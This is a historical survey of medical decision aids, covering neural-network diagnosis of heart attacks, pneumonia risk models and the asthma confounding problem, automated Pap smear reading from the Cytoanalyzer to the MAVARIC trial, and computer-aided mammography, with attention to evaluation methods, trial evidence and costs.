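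Baxt, Shofer and colleagues (2002), in *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*, acknowledged another gap in the earlier studies, which had not measured the network's performance in real time, when many of the facts it uses may not be available. They trained and tested a new network on 2,204 patients, using 40 facts available at the first evaluation, including blood tests for heart damage. It detected 121 of 128 heart attacks, with a specificity of 95.9%, although 5% of its inputs were missing on average. *A neural network aid for the early diagnosis of cardiac ischemia* (2002) used the same patients for a broader and harder task, detecting a shortage of blood to the heart whether or not a heart attack had followed. Sensitivity fell to 88.1% and specificity to 86.2%, with 41% of the blood-test results missing.

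Twelve years after the first study, Baxt and colleagues still called the network a "potential" aid, and it does not seem to have entered routine care. In 2004 Judd Hollander, Baxt and others reported that the share of patients admitted did not fall when an emergency department gave physicians the network's output while they were treating patients with chest pain. The physicians hardly ever said the output had changed what they did. They were probably already admitting anyone they had doubts about, and they had little reason to send those patients home on the advice of a network that misses one heart attack in twenty.

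### What Wyatt asked developers to prove

Two British researchers, Anna Hart and Jeremy Wyatt, had raised the problem of testing such systems in *Evaluating Black-Boxes as Medical Decision Aids* (1990), which grew out of their own study of neural networks. When a program such as MYCIN displays its rules, a doctor can reject bad advice by finding the bad rule. A black box gives only its answer, so the evidence from testing has to be stronger.

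Wyatt returned to the subject in a 1995 *Lancet* comment, *Nervous about Artificial Neural Networks?* He doubted that the networks had the accuracy that was supposed to make up for their opacity. Dybowski (2000), in *Neural Computation in Medicine*, quotes his main evidence, the European StatLog project, which compared 5 neural methods with 19 statistical and decision-tree methods on 22 datasets. A neural method came first on only one dataset, which concerned DNA sequences. Traditional statistical methods came first on 15, including all three medical datasets.

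The same year, Wyatt and the statistician Douglas Altman argued in the *British Medical Journal* that doctors should use a predictive model only if they find it credible and its developers have shown that it is accurate, works in places other than where they built it, and improves care. Baxt had good evidence of accuracy by then, but little evidence on the other points.

Dybowski replied by quoting StatLog's own conclusion that neural networks gave "either the best or near best predictive performance in nearly all cases". Both descriptions can be true, because a method that comes a close second on every data set never wins but is still a safe choice. Wyatt's count shows, though, that a developer could not assume a network would beat a simpler formula, and Dybowski agreed that anyone proposing a network should first compare it with standard methods.

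Dybowski argued that doctors were applying a double standard on opacity. They would generally accept a statistical model that had done well in cross-validation and prospective tests over a wide range of patients, as long as someone kept monitoring it, and he saw no reason to treat a neural network differently. But he also listed two advantages of a model that people can read. They might learn something new from it, and they might spot an error where it contradicted known facts. A group in Pittsburgh had already found an error of that kind.

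### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is more comfortable and far cheaper than hospital care. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. The researchers trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352, about 11% of whom had died within 60 days of admission. The neural network had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights, and took 24 hours to train.

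Cooper and colleagues judged the models by a measure suited to the decision. Each model ranked the test patients by risk, and the researchers counted the deaths among those it ranked safest. Fewer than 1.5% of the patients in each model's safest 30% died. The eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of one another throughout the range tested. The researchers calculated that it would take at least 27,000 test patients, and usually far more, to show reliably that any of the other models differed from logistic regression.

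Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) found, using the same patients, that ordinary accuracy would have been a poor guide here. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, they built sets of if-then rules and varied how much more heavily they penalized calling a dying patient "low risk" than calling a survivor "high risk".

| Cost of the worse error | Patients called low risk | Survivors among them | Overall accuracy |
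|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 98.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| 10 times | 67.2% | 97.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 times | 34.9% | 99.0% | 44.6% |

The doctors on the project wanted a low-risk group in which about 99% of patients survived. The rules that met this standard classified fewer than half of all patients correctly.

The network had a clearer lead in a second set of data, which included patients treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained models on 1,601 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain emergencies requiring intensive care, and tested them on 686 others. Their best model averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each. During training, these networks also predicted related outcomes, such as the length of a hospital stay.

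| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.854 |
| Best version of simple Bayes | 0.854 |
| If-then rules | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 |

The gap between 0.86 and 0.77, which later accounts of the project often cite, overstates the loss in performance from giving up the neural network. The logistic regression had reached 0.829 when trained on only 800 patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their way of choosing its variables had worsened the larger version. The if-then rules, which anyone could read, scored only 0.012 below the best network, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

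### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project did not use its neural networks on patients. While Rich Caruana was training the networks in the 1990s, a colleague's rule-learning program produced a surprising rule from the same data, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

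Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but when the team asked them about the rule, they thought the pattern was probably real, according to Caruana (2017) in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often sending them straight to intensive care, which works so well that fewer of them die. If a hospital relied on a model that scored them as low-risk because of their low death rate, it might send them home without that treatment.

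The team could delete a bad rule, or change the weight on asthma in a logistic regression. They could also have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried that they could not check it for other faults of the same kind. If pregnant women also received especially careful treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was safe, and nobody would have known. So they decided to go ahead only with models they could read.

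This history rests mainly on Caruana's recollection, since none of the project's three papers discussed above mentions the asthma rule. The 1997 paper does say that networks are hard to inspect or to correct with medical knowledge, and calls this a weakness. But the 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, recommends seeking the most accurate model possible and names the lack of electronic patient records as the practical obstacle to using the network. Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again in the old data in 2015, so the pattern itself is not in doubt. Their explanation for it is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing asthma patients who had received different care.

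### Why a held-out test could not find the fault

The model estimated a patient's risk of dying with the care hospitals usually gave such patients. To decide whom to send home, a doctor needs to know the risk without that care. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care, so testing the model on them could show only how well it estimated the risk with care.

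The more dangerous model can even score better on a held-out test. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive treatment, and that 20% would die at home. One model predicts a 5% risk for these patients and another predicts 20%. A common way to score predictions is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0.

| Predicted risk | Error if treated intensively | Error if sent home |
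|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.0700 | 0.1600 |

The hospital's records contain only the outcomes for the middle column, where the first model has the smaller error. The second model is better for deciding who can go home, but there are no outcomes to prove it because the hospital did not send these patients home.

More data of the same kind would not have corrected the model's prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to survive. The records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, all of which shared this pattern, and a test at another hospital would have given the same result if its doctors also took special care of people with asthma. The prediction was still useful for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the model to predict that more asthma patients will survive, because they do.

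Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that relying on a model built only from hospital patients means assuming that those at low risk in hospital would be at no greater risk at home. The 2005 data included patients treated at home, but doctors had chosen which patients to send home. At the threshold that Cooper and colleagues examined, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of these had a serious outcome. This was a lower rate than among the 280 patients whom doctors had treated at home, who also had five serious outcomes. But 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that they would have done just as well at home.

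Only an experiment could test that assumption. Sending patients home at random would be unethical, so the 1997 paper proposed giving a model's advice to a random group of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used the records of the same 14,199 patients to build a simpler model, a score that sorts people into five risk classes. A doctor can add it up on paper, and it does not include asthma, so having asthma cannot lower anyone's score. This model did get a controlled trial, with 1,743 patients, published in 2000. Hospitals that used the score as part of a treatment plan admitted fewer low-risk patients, with no sign of harm.

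### Extracting rules from a network

Some researchers hoped to keep the network and still find out what it had learned. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin, describes TREPAN, a program that turns a trained network into a decision tree. TREPAN generates artificial cases that resemble the training data, runs the network on them, and builds a tree to match its answers, without using the network's weights. A branch might test whether a patient has at least two of three listed symptoms. Because TREPAN can always generate more cases, it doesn't run short of them in the lower branches, as ordinary tree-building programs do. It repeatedly splits the branch expected to bring the tree's answers closest to the network's, and stops while the tree is still small enough for people to read.

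The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the network agree. A tree can have high fidelity and still leave out something important. Suppose a network makes recommendations for 10,000 pneumonia patients and sends 100 of them home only because they have asthma. A tree that leaves out asthma could still agree with the network on the other 9,900, for a fidelity of 99%. People reading the tree would find nothing wrong, and the 100 patients would be in danger. A larger tree would be more likely to include the asthma rule, but it would be harder to read.

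Even if the tree revealed the rule, correcting the tree would not correct the network. The developers would have to retrain the network and extract a new tree, or use the tree instead and accept any loss of accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues took another route in 2015 and built a model that was readable from the start. It gives each fact about the patient its own curve, which shows how many points that fact adds to the risk score at each value, and it includes ten pairs of facts whose effects depend on each other:

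score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

On the 4,352 test patients from the 1990s, this model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. Its curves again showed asthma lowering the risk. They also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering it, which the rule-learning program had not revealed twenty years earlier. Reading the program's rules had therefore exposed only some of the faults that a network trained on the same data might contain.

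The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing measurements as zero, and 91% of the patients had a zero for heart rate.

An expert can flatten or redraw a suspicious curve, but has to decide what the correct curve is. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not work, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing. Doctors could see at once that something was wrong with the asthma curve, but Caruana and colleagues only suspected that early and aggressive care also explained the curves for chest pain and lung disease. They recommended investigating those two curves further before anyone changed them.

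## Automated Pap smear reading, 1954 to 2011

When a machine picks out a suspicious cell on a Pap smear, a trained reader can check the choice by looking at the cell. People and machines could therefore share the work. Over half a century, engineers tried several ways of dividing it, with very different results.

### A few cells among hundreds of thousands

A doctor takes a smear by scraping cells from the cervix and spreading them on a glass slide. A trained reader, called a cytotechnologist, then searches the slide for cells with large or irregular nuclei, which can indicate cancer or changes that may lead to it years later. If a biopsy confirms such changes, a simple operation can remove them.

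A slide typically holds a few hundred thousand cells, and sometimes only three or four of them show anything wrong. According to *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears*, the reader has to look at about 1,000 fields of view in five to ten minutes, or two or three every second. About 95% of slides are normal, which makes the work monotonous.

Better slide reading can prevent only some false negatives. AHRQ's *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, the US government's 1999 assessment of the new machines, attributed two-thirds of them to sampling errors, in which abnormal cells never reach the slide, and the remaining third to readers overlooking the cells.

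### The Cytoanalyzer

In the mid-1950s Airborne Instruments Laboratory, a company in Mineola, New York, developed the first machine for reading Pap smears, the Cytoanalyzer. There were too few technicians to screen every woman, and Bostrom, Sawyer and Tolles (1959), in *Instrumentation for Automatically Prescreening Cytological Smears*, proposed that a machine set aside the clearly negative smears and leave the rest to people. According to *Cytoanalyzer*, a note in the journal *Public Health Reports*, a scanning microscope measured the size and optical density of each nucleus, and a computer counted the measurements that fell in an "abnormal" zone.

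The first trial, in Memphis in 1958–59, covered 1,184 smears, 21 of them from women with cancer. In *Field Trial of the Cytoanalyzer*, Courtney, Hilberg and colleagues (1960) set the cut-off at the lowest score of any cancer smear. More than a third of the smears scored below it, so technicians could have skipped them without missing a cancer. Courtney and colleagues called the results encouraging.

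The perfect detection rate was guaranteed, however, because no cancer in the trial could score below a cut-off chosen this way. If a new cancer resembles the 21 in the trial, each of the 22 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one has a 1 in 22 chance of scoring below the old minimum and being missed. Among 58 new cancers, two or three would be missed on average.

The second trial had 58 positive smears among 11,136. Spencer and Bostrom (1962) reported in *Performance of the Cytoanalyzer in Recent Clinical Trials* that when the machine set aside the same share of smears as before, 6 of the 58 were among them. Even if neither the machine nor the smears had changed, the chance of six or more misses would have been about 15%. The earlier figure may therefore have been too good from the start.

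Spencer and Bostrom judged this performance inadequate for practical use. They found that the Cytoanalyzer's scores rose with the proportion of white blood cells on the slide. Slides with many white cells had more and larger clumps of nuclei, and these clumps produced most of the "abnormal" measurements, while typical abnormal nuclei consistently failed to register as abnormal. The machine had relied on a shortcut, presumably because cancer and inflammation often occur together.

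This expensive failure damaged automation's reputation in the United States, and for two decades most of the work took place in Europe and Japan. Toshiba built four generations of a machine called CYBEST and tried them in the Japanese screening programme, but never sold one. By the mid-1980s some European prototypes were about as accurate as people, but the microscopes and computers still cost too much.

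### How PAPNET shared the work

American interest in automated reading revived in the late 1980s, after press reports of laboratories where cytotechnologists had to read several hundred slides a day. In 1988 Congress limited cytotechnologists to 100 slides a day and required laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the slides read as normal. Neuromedical Systems, a company in Suffern, New York, designed PAPNET to recheck every slide read as normal.

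*Smear Campaign* (1996), an article about the new machines in the trade magazine In Vivo, describes Neuromedical's procedure. After a cytotechnologist had read a slide as negative, the laboratory sent it to one of the company's scanning centres. There a microscope scanned the slide, a conventional program picked out objects that might be abnormal cells, and a neural network ranked them. The centre recorded pictures of the 128 highest-ranked objects on tape and returned the tape with the slide. A specially trained cytotechnologist looked at the pictures and, if any seemed suspicious, examined the slide again under a microscope.

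Readers could see and judge each cell that PAPNET's network ranked highly, so nobody needed to know why it ranked highly. The lack of an explanation mattered more for the cells the network left out, but a person had already searched the whole slide once. PAPNET could therefore do little harm beyond the time and money it took, though it was unclear how much it would find.

An advisory panel unanimously recommended approving PAPNET in August 1995. The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reported the main evidence. In a test of 1,247 smears, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97%. Neuromedical also studied 228 women with cervical cancer and found that laboratories had misread earlier smears from 72 of them. One of its scientists said PAPNET could have led to a diagnosis at least a year sooner for 92% of those women.

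Both tests used a much higher proportion of abnormal slides than a laboratory normally sees. In the first, 43% were abnormal, compared with about 5% in ordinary work, and readers are likely to stay more alert when they find abnormalities that often. The second showed that PAPNET could find cells that people had missed, but not how many slides a laboratory would have to recheck to find one such case. The FDA approved PAPNET on November 8, 1995, as a supplement to manual reading.

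### What the rechecking found

A large laboratory in Sydney used PAPNET to recheck every smear that its staff had read as normal between January and September 1995. *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996) reported that 266 of the 54,658 smears were abnormal. Most had low-grade changes, which often clear up without treatment. Biopsies confirmed high-grade lesions, the more serious precancerous changes, in 22 women.

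A US armed forces laboratory found much less when it used PAPNET to recheck 5,478 smears that technicians had read as normal. PAPNET helped find unusual cells on six slides, but a panel of experts decided that none of the cells were even precancerous. Timothy O'Leary and colleagues published the study in January 1998, and The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory executives, reprinted the Associated Press story about it.

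| | Sydney | US armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Smears already read as normal | 54,658 | 5,478 |
| Smears with abnormal or unusual cells on rechecking | 266 | 6 |
| Serious lesions found | 22 | 0 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. At Sydney's rate, about two serious lesions would have been expected in the armed forces sample, and the chance of finding none was about 11%. The difference in milder abnormalities is too large to be chance, since Sydney's rate would have produced about 27 instead of six. The armed forces laboratory may have made fewer mistakes in the first place, or the experts may have been less willing to call a cell abnormal. An outside researcher pointed out that military women usually had a smear every year, so fewer of them would have an old, undetected lesion.

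Farnsworth and colleagues did not have a second person reread the same smears without PAPNET, so their study cannot show how many of the 22 lesions an ordinary second reading would have found. They also tested PAPNET on 1,022 smears already read as abnormal. With its help, readers detected all 122 high-grade lesions and both cancers, but they called 98 of the 807 low-grade smears normal.

The British PRISMATIC trial, published in *The Lancet* in 1999, tested PAPNET as a replacement for the first manual reading. On about 21,700 smears, readers using PAPNET were about as sensitive as those working by hand, raised fewer false alarms, and needed about four minutes per smear instead of ten. A laboratory could save money by using PAPNET this way, but the FDA had approved it only for rechecking.

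In 1999, AHRQ found that hardly any research on the new machines met its standards. It required studies to have checked negative results as well as positive ones, by biopsy or by colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. Without that check, a study cannot count the disease that every reading missed. Of 939 publications, 86 qualified. Eighty-four of them concerned conventional smears, one concerned PAPNET and none concerned AutoPap, its main rival. When AHRQ relaxed this rule and accepted another reading of the slide as the ground truth, the new technologies appeared more sensitive, but nobody could say how many false alarms they caused.

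The assessors also calculated that better reading was worth more where women had smears less often. If a reading misses a lesion, a woman who has yearly smears has another chance to have it found within twelve months, while one who waits three years may not.

### Why PAPNET failed

In 1990 Neuromedical hoped to charge $5 a smear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*. By 1998 laboratories were paying the company $18 and, on its advice, billing patients $35. According to the armed forces study, a PAPNET recheck cost $9.38 a slide, compared with about $3 for a technician with a microscope.

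At $18 a slide, Sydney's 54,658 smears would have cost almost $1 million, or about $45,000 for each serious lesion found. Readers went through 126 sets of pictures a day, three times their manual rate, but still needed about 20 working days per lesion. The laboratory had already read every slide by hand, so all of this money and time was extra. Some laboratories also doubted that insurers would pay.

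Neuromedical therefore advertised to women and their doctors. In February 1996 the College of American Pathologists complained to the FDA that the company was exaggerating the number of missed cases to frighten women into asking for PAPNET, and that the advertising might put them off having smears at all. The Dark Report considered this marketing one of the company's two crucial mistakes, along with making laboratories ship their slides to a scanning centre instead of selling them the machine.

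PAPNET's maker spent $31.7 million in its 1995 fiscal year and took in $2.5 million. Its shares fell from $24 in January 1996 to less than $3 two years later. It hoped to win approval for first readings by about mid-1999, but went bankrupt that spring, around when the PRISMATIC results appeared. The FDA's *PAPNET (R) TESTING SYSTEM* (1995) records that PAPNET's approval formally ended in 2009.

The evidence for PAPNET was incomplete, but laboratories had a simpler objection, its price. They could believe that PAPNET found missed cases and still decide that it found too few to justify paying for it.

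### AutoPap from rechecking to first reading

NeoPath, a company near Seattle, built AutoPap to judge whole slides. The machine measured dozens of features of the objects on a slide and combined them into a score for how likely the slide was to be abnormal. It did not show anyone the cells on which it based the score.

The FDA at first allowed AutoPap only for choosing which slides to recheck. Its notice *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) dates the approval to September 29, 1995, and restricts the machine to slides that a person had already read as normal. Laboratories already had to recheck a tenth of these, and usually picked them at random. Suppose 50 of 10,000 slides read as normal are abnormal. A random 15% would contain seven or eight of them on average. According to AHRQ, the 10% to 15% of slides with the highest AutoPap scores should contain 70%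 to 80% of them, or 35 to 40, though the second reader still has to recognize them as abnormal.

AutoPap cost laboratories $4 to $5 a slide, less than PAPNET, but it too added to their expenses. One laboratory director, who owned shares in both companies, told In Vivo that nobody had developed these machines to "wind up as quality control devices". Laboratories would save money mainly on slides that no person had to read.

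In June 1996 NeoPath applied for permission to do this, and the advisory panel turned it down in September. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reports that NeoPath amended the application in August 1997 with prospective data from about 31,500 slides. These data were the main change between the rejection and the approval. The new study tested AutoPap in its intended use, and the final analysis covered just over 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Oncology News International reported that AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than current practice.

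NeoPath's chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report that the company had also deliberately asked to set aside a smaller share of slides than it thought AutoPap could. The panel voted unanimously in January 1998 for approval with conditions, and the FDA agreed in May. People would read the remaining slides, guided by AutoPap's ranking.

The study gave good evidence that a laboratory using AutoPap in this way did at least as well as one without it. It gave weaker evidence about the unread slides, because people still read three-quarters of all slides and could have produced most of the improvement. None of the AutoPap studies that AHRQ found followed up negative slides with biopsy or colposcopy.

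### The MAVARIC trial

NeoPath merged with another company in 1999 to form TriPath Imaging, and AutoPap developed into FocalPoint. The new system still sorted slides, but after scoring a slide it also directed the reader's microscope to ten fields of view. The reader searched the whole slide only if something in those fields looked abnormal. A rival, the ThinPrep Imaging System, showed 22 fields but did not sort slides. Designers of computer aids for mammography, which mark suspicious spots on breast X-rays, divided the work between machine and reader in the same way.

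Many studies reported that readers guided by the machine found more disease, but most had serious weaknesses. Some compared machine-guided reading of liquid-based slides with manual reading of conventional smears. For a liquid-based slide, the doctor rinses the sample into a vial, and the laboratory removes blood and mucus and spreads the cells in a thin, even layer. In one trial of 11,416 split samples, readers missed 28 abnormalities on conventional smears, 9 on liquid-based slides read manually and 14 on liquid-based slides read with the machine. Anyone who compared only the 28 and the 14 would have credited the machine with an improvement that came from better slides.

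The British health service paid for a randomized trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), which included 72,837 samples collected from women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. The researchers randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and 48,271 to a machine-assisted reading followed by a manual one. If the two results differed, doctors acted on the worse one, so the trial did not put any woman at risk by relying on the machine.

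Kitchener and colleagues tried to keep the manual readers from knowing which slides had already had an assisted reading. Nobody marked the slides during that reading, although laboratories normally mark suspicious cells in ink. The ThinPrep machine needed a darker stain, so the laboratory used that stain on every ThinPrep slide, including those the machine would not read. The study included slides with only a manual reading partly so that the readers could not assume every slide had already had an assisted one.

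The main outcome was the detection of moderate or worse precancerous changes, the point at which doctors treat, as confirmed by biopsy. The trial could not count disease that both readings missed, but it did not need to. Suppose D women in the paired group have the disease, assisted reading finds a of them, and manual reading finds m. Then

relative sensitivity = (a/D) / (m/D) = a/m,

and the unknown D cancels out. This works because both readings used the same slides.

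Assisted reading found 8% fewer cases than manual reading, a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (the upper end of the 95% interval was 0.95). If manual reading finds 79% of all disease, assisted reading finds about 73%. Specificity was 0.6% higher with assisted reading, a gain Kitchener and colleagues considered too small to matter to patients.

The readings disagreed in both directions, as the slides that one method called abnormal and the other called normal show:

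| Result on the slide | Manual reading only | Assisted reading only |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade change, with a positive virus test | 317 | 125 |
| High-grade change | 47 | 12 |

Each method caught some abnormalities that the other missed, but manual reading caught far more of these. The machines also failed to process 3.6% of the slides. For those slides, the researchers counted the manual result for both methods, which could only make the methods' results look more alike.

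Adding an assisted reading to a manual one had no measurable benefit either. Doctors found disease in 1.5% of women whose slides had both readings and 1.6% of those whose slides had only a manual one, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Shown but not recognized

The machines might have missed these cases by selecting the wrong parts of the slide for readers to examine. To find out, two pathologists and the trial's laboratory coordinator reviewed the fields the machine had selected on slides from women with confirmed disease but conflicting readings. They did not know either result, and the set also included ten slides on which both readings had correctly found disease.

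In most of the missed cases, the machine had selected fields containing the abnormal cells, but the reader looked at the cells and passed the slide as normal. Engineers testing the machine alone would have counted these cases as successes.

The trial did not establish why assisted readers failed to recognize cells that manual readers caught on the same slides. Assisted readers read 60% to 80% more slides a day, so they may have looked less carefully. They also saw only small samples of each slide, and a few odd cells may be easier to dismiss without the rest for comparison. Most of them found assisted reading more monotonous and preferred to work by hand.

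FocalPoint did much better when it sorted slides on its own. It marked 22% of slides "no further review", and these contained only 3.1% of the disease detected in the trial. A random 22% of slides would have contained about seven times as much. Since about 1.5% of the women had disease, roughly one in 500 of the set-aside slides would have come from a woman who needed treatment. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the 3.1% leaves out disease that no reading detected.

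The trial included some samples from women attending hospital clinics because of an earlier abnormal result. Among routine samples alone, sorting would have missed less than 1% of the disease. This supports the FDA's 1998 decision to exclude slides that a laboratory had marked "high risk".

Sorting slides was much easier than guiding a reader, so these results do not mean that the machine read better than a person. When sorting, it had to decide only the clearest fifth of the slides and could leave every doubtful one to people. When it guided a reader, the pair had to get the difficult slides right as well. But the trial does show that involving a person is not a safeguard in itself. A laboratory that distrusted unread slides and insisted that a person look at selected fields of every slide would have chosen the arrangement with the worse record.

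Kitchener and colleagues advised against assisted reading. It cost about as much per case found as manual reading (£2,892 compared with £2,838), because the price of the equipment cancelled out the savings from faster reading. They thought sorting deserved further consideration, since it saved money and staff time even if laboratories kept a quick manual check.

### The move to HPV testing

By then researchers knew that nearly all cervical cancer results from infection with certain types of human papillomavirus (HPV). A laboratory can test for the virus's DNA in the liquid left over from a sample, without anyone looking at a cell. The test detects more precancerous disease than a smear does, but it also flags many women whose infections will clear on their own. A woman without the virus has so little risk in the next few years that she can wait longer for her next test. Because the virus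 causes the disease, the result also comes with an explanation, which AutoPap's score lacked.

In April 2014 the FDA approved the first HPV test for use as a stand-alone first-line screening test, for women aged 25 and over (FDA's *COBAS HPV TEST* (2014)). England had switched its whole programme to HPV testing first by the end of 2019, and its laboratories now read slides only from women who test positive. *Automated screening of Papanicolaou tests* (2019), a review in *Diagnostic Cytopathology*, called fully automated screening "an unrealized aspiration". HPV testing had meanwhile removed most of the normal slides that AutoPap was good at setting aside. The remaining slides came from women at higher risk, for whom leaving a fifth of the slides unread would be hardest to justify.

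## Computer-aided mammography, 1998 to 2026

A radiologist who reads screening mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, does much the same task as a cytotechnologist reading smears. About five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the only sign may be a faint mass or a cluster of tiny calcium specks. In 1998 American radiologists gained a computer aid that marked suspicious places and left the judgement to them. Readers in the MAVARIC trial sometimes looked straight at abnormal cells that a machine had picked out and still called the slide normal. The mammography aid should have been safer, because radiologists were supposed to search the whole image before seeing the machine's choices.

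### Marks on the film

R2 Technology of Los Altos, California, developed the ImageChecker M1000 from research at the University of Chicago. The machine listed at $179,500, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). It scanned the films with a laser and used neural networks to separate possible lesions from normal tissue. The radiologist first read the films as usual, then switched on a display that marked the suspicious areas and looked at those areas again on the original films. As with PAPNET's pictures of cells, the radiologist could judge each area without knowing why the machine had marked it.

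Nearly all the marks were false. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, tried software of this kind on the films of 120 women, 89 of whom did not have cancer. It placed an average of 2.8 marks per woman and marked the films of 82% of the women without cancer. Overlapping normal tissue can look like a mass in a flat image, and harmless calcium deposits are common. A higher threshold would have removed some correct marks along with the false ones, and a false mark seemed a minor problem, since a radiologist can usually dismiss one in seconds.

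Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, and the radiologist finds four of the cancers without help. If the software makes 2.8 marks per woman, the radiologist has to consider about 2,800 marks to find the one or two on the fifth cancer.

### The evidence for approval

The FDA approved ImageChecker on June 26, 1998, about six months after R2 applied (FDA, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*). An advisory panel had endorsed the device unanimously. In its announcement, the FDA (1998) said that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It based the approval on R2's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms.

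The main published evidence does not measure such an improvement. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne et al., 2000) examined 1,083 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The previous mammogram was available for 427 of them, and 286 of those cancers were visible on it in hindsight. Panels of radiologists reviewed the visible cases blind and judged that 115 had warranted recalling the woman for more tests. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%.

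This is good evidence that the software could mark cancers that radiologists had missed. It implies a higher detection rate only if the radiologists would have acted on the marks, and the FDA's figure probably depends on that assumption. The FDA estimated that 20 cancers in 100 were missed, and that about half of these had cancerous features that the radiologist had overlooked. If the software marks 77% of those ten and the radiologist acts on every correct mark, the detection rate rises from 80 to 87.7 in 100, or "almost 88".

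Burhenne and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the marks "could have potentially helped". They also measured how often 14 radiologists recalled women before and after their clinics installed the system, and found no significant increase (8.3% before and 7.6% after). This suggested that the software had not increased false alarms, but the recall rate would also have stayed flat if the radiologists had dismissed nearly every mark, including the correct ones. Nobody followed the women to see whether clinics with the software found more cancers, or whether fewer women fell ill between screenings.

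R2's claims for ImageChecker became more modest after approval. The FDA had allowed the company to state that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, the device could lead to the early detection of "an additional 30,500". According to beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*, a copy of the FDA's record, the agency approved different wording in February 2002. R2 could now state that the device could lead to *earlier* detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers that screening already found, in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before. The new claim still described what radiologists might have done. The 23.4% and its published interval of 19.4% to 27.4% are exactly what 100 cancers out of 427 would give, so the claim probably came from the same set of old films.

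### Payment and adoption

Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging in 1998 that the machine was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". He wondered who would pay for it. In 2001 fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms involved computer-aided detection (CAD).

Congress then required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a later review. The switch from film to digital mammography also made CAD easier to adopt, because clinics no longer had to scan films for the software to analyse.

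By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 for each use and many private insurers more than $20. At those rates, a clinic that screened 10,000 women a year would collect between $70,000 and $200,000, enough to cover ImageChecker's original list price in one to three years. Radiologists could count on being paid for CAD even if it found no additional cancers, whereas PAPNET's maker had struggled to persuade laboratories that insurers would pay for rechecking Pap smears.

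### Results in ordinary clinics

The first large study of CAD in everyday use appeared in April 2007, almost nine years after the approval. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues linked cancer registries to 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. They counted a cancer as missed if the radiologist judged the mammogram normal but a doctor diagnosed cancer within a year.

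Seven of the facilities had started using ImageChecker during the study. Their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and they performed about 20% more biopsies per 1,000 women. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could easily have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 women barely changed. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. The researchers estimated that clinics using the software would recall 157 more women and biopsy 15 more for each additional cancer found.

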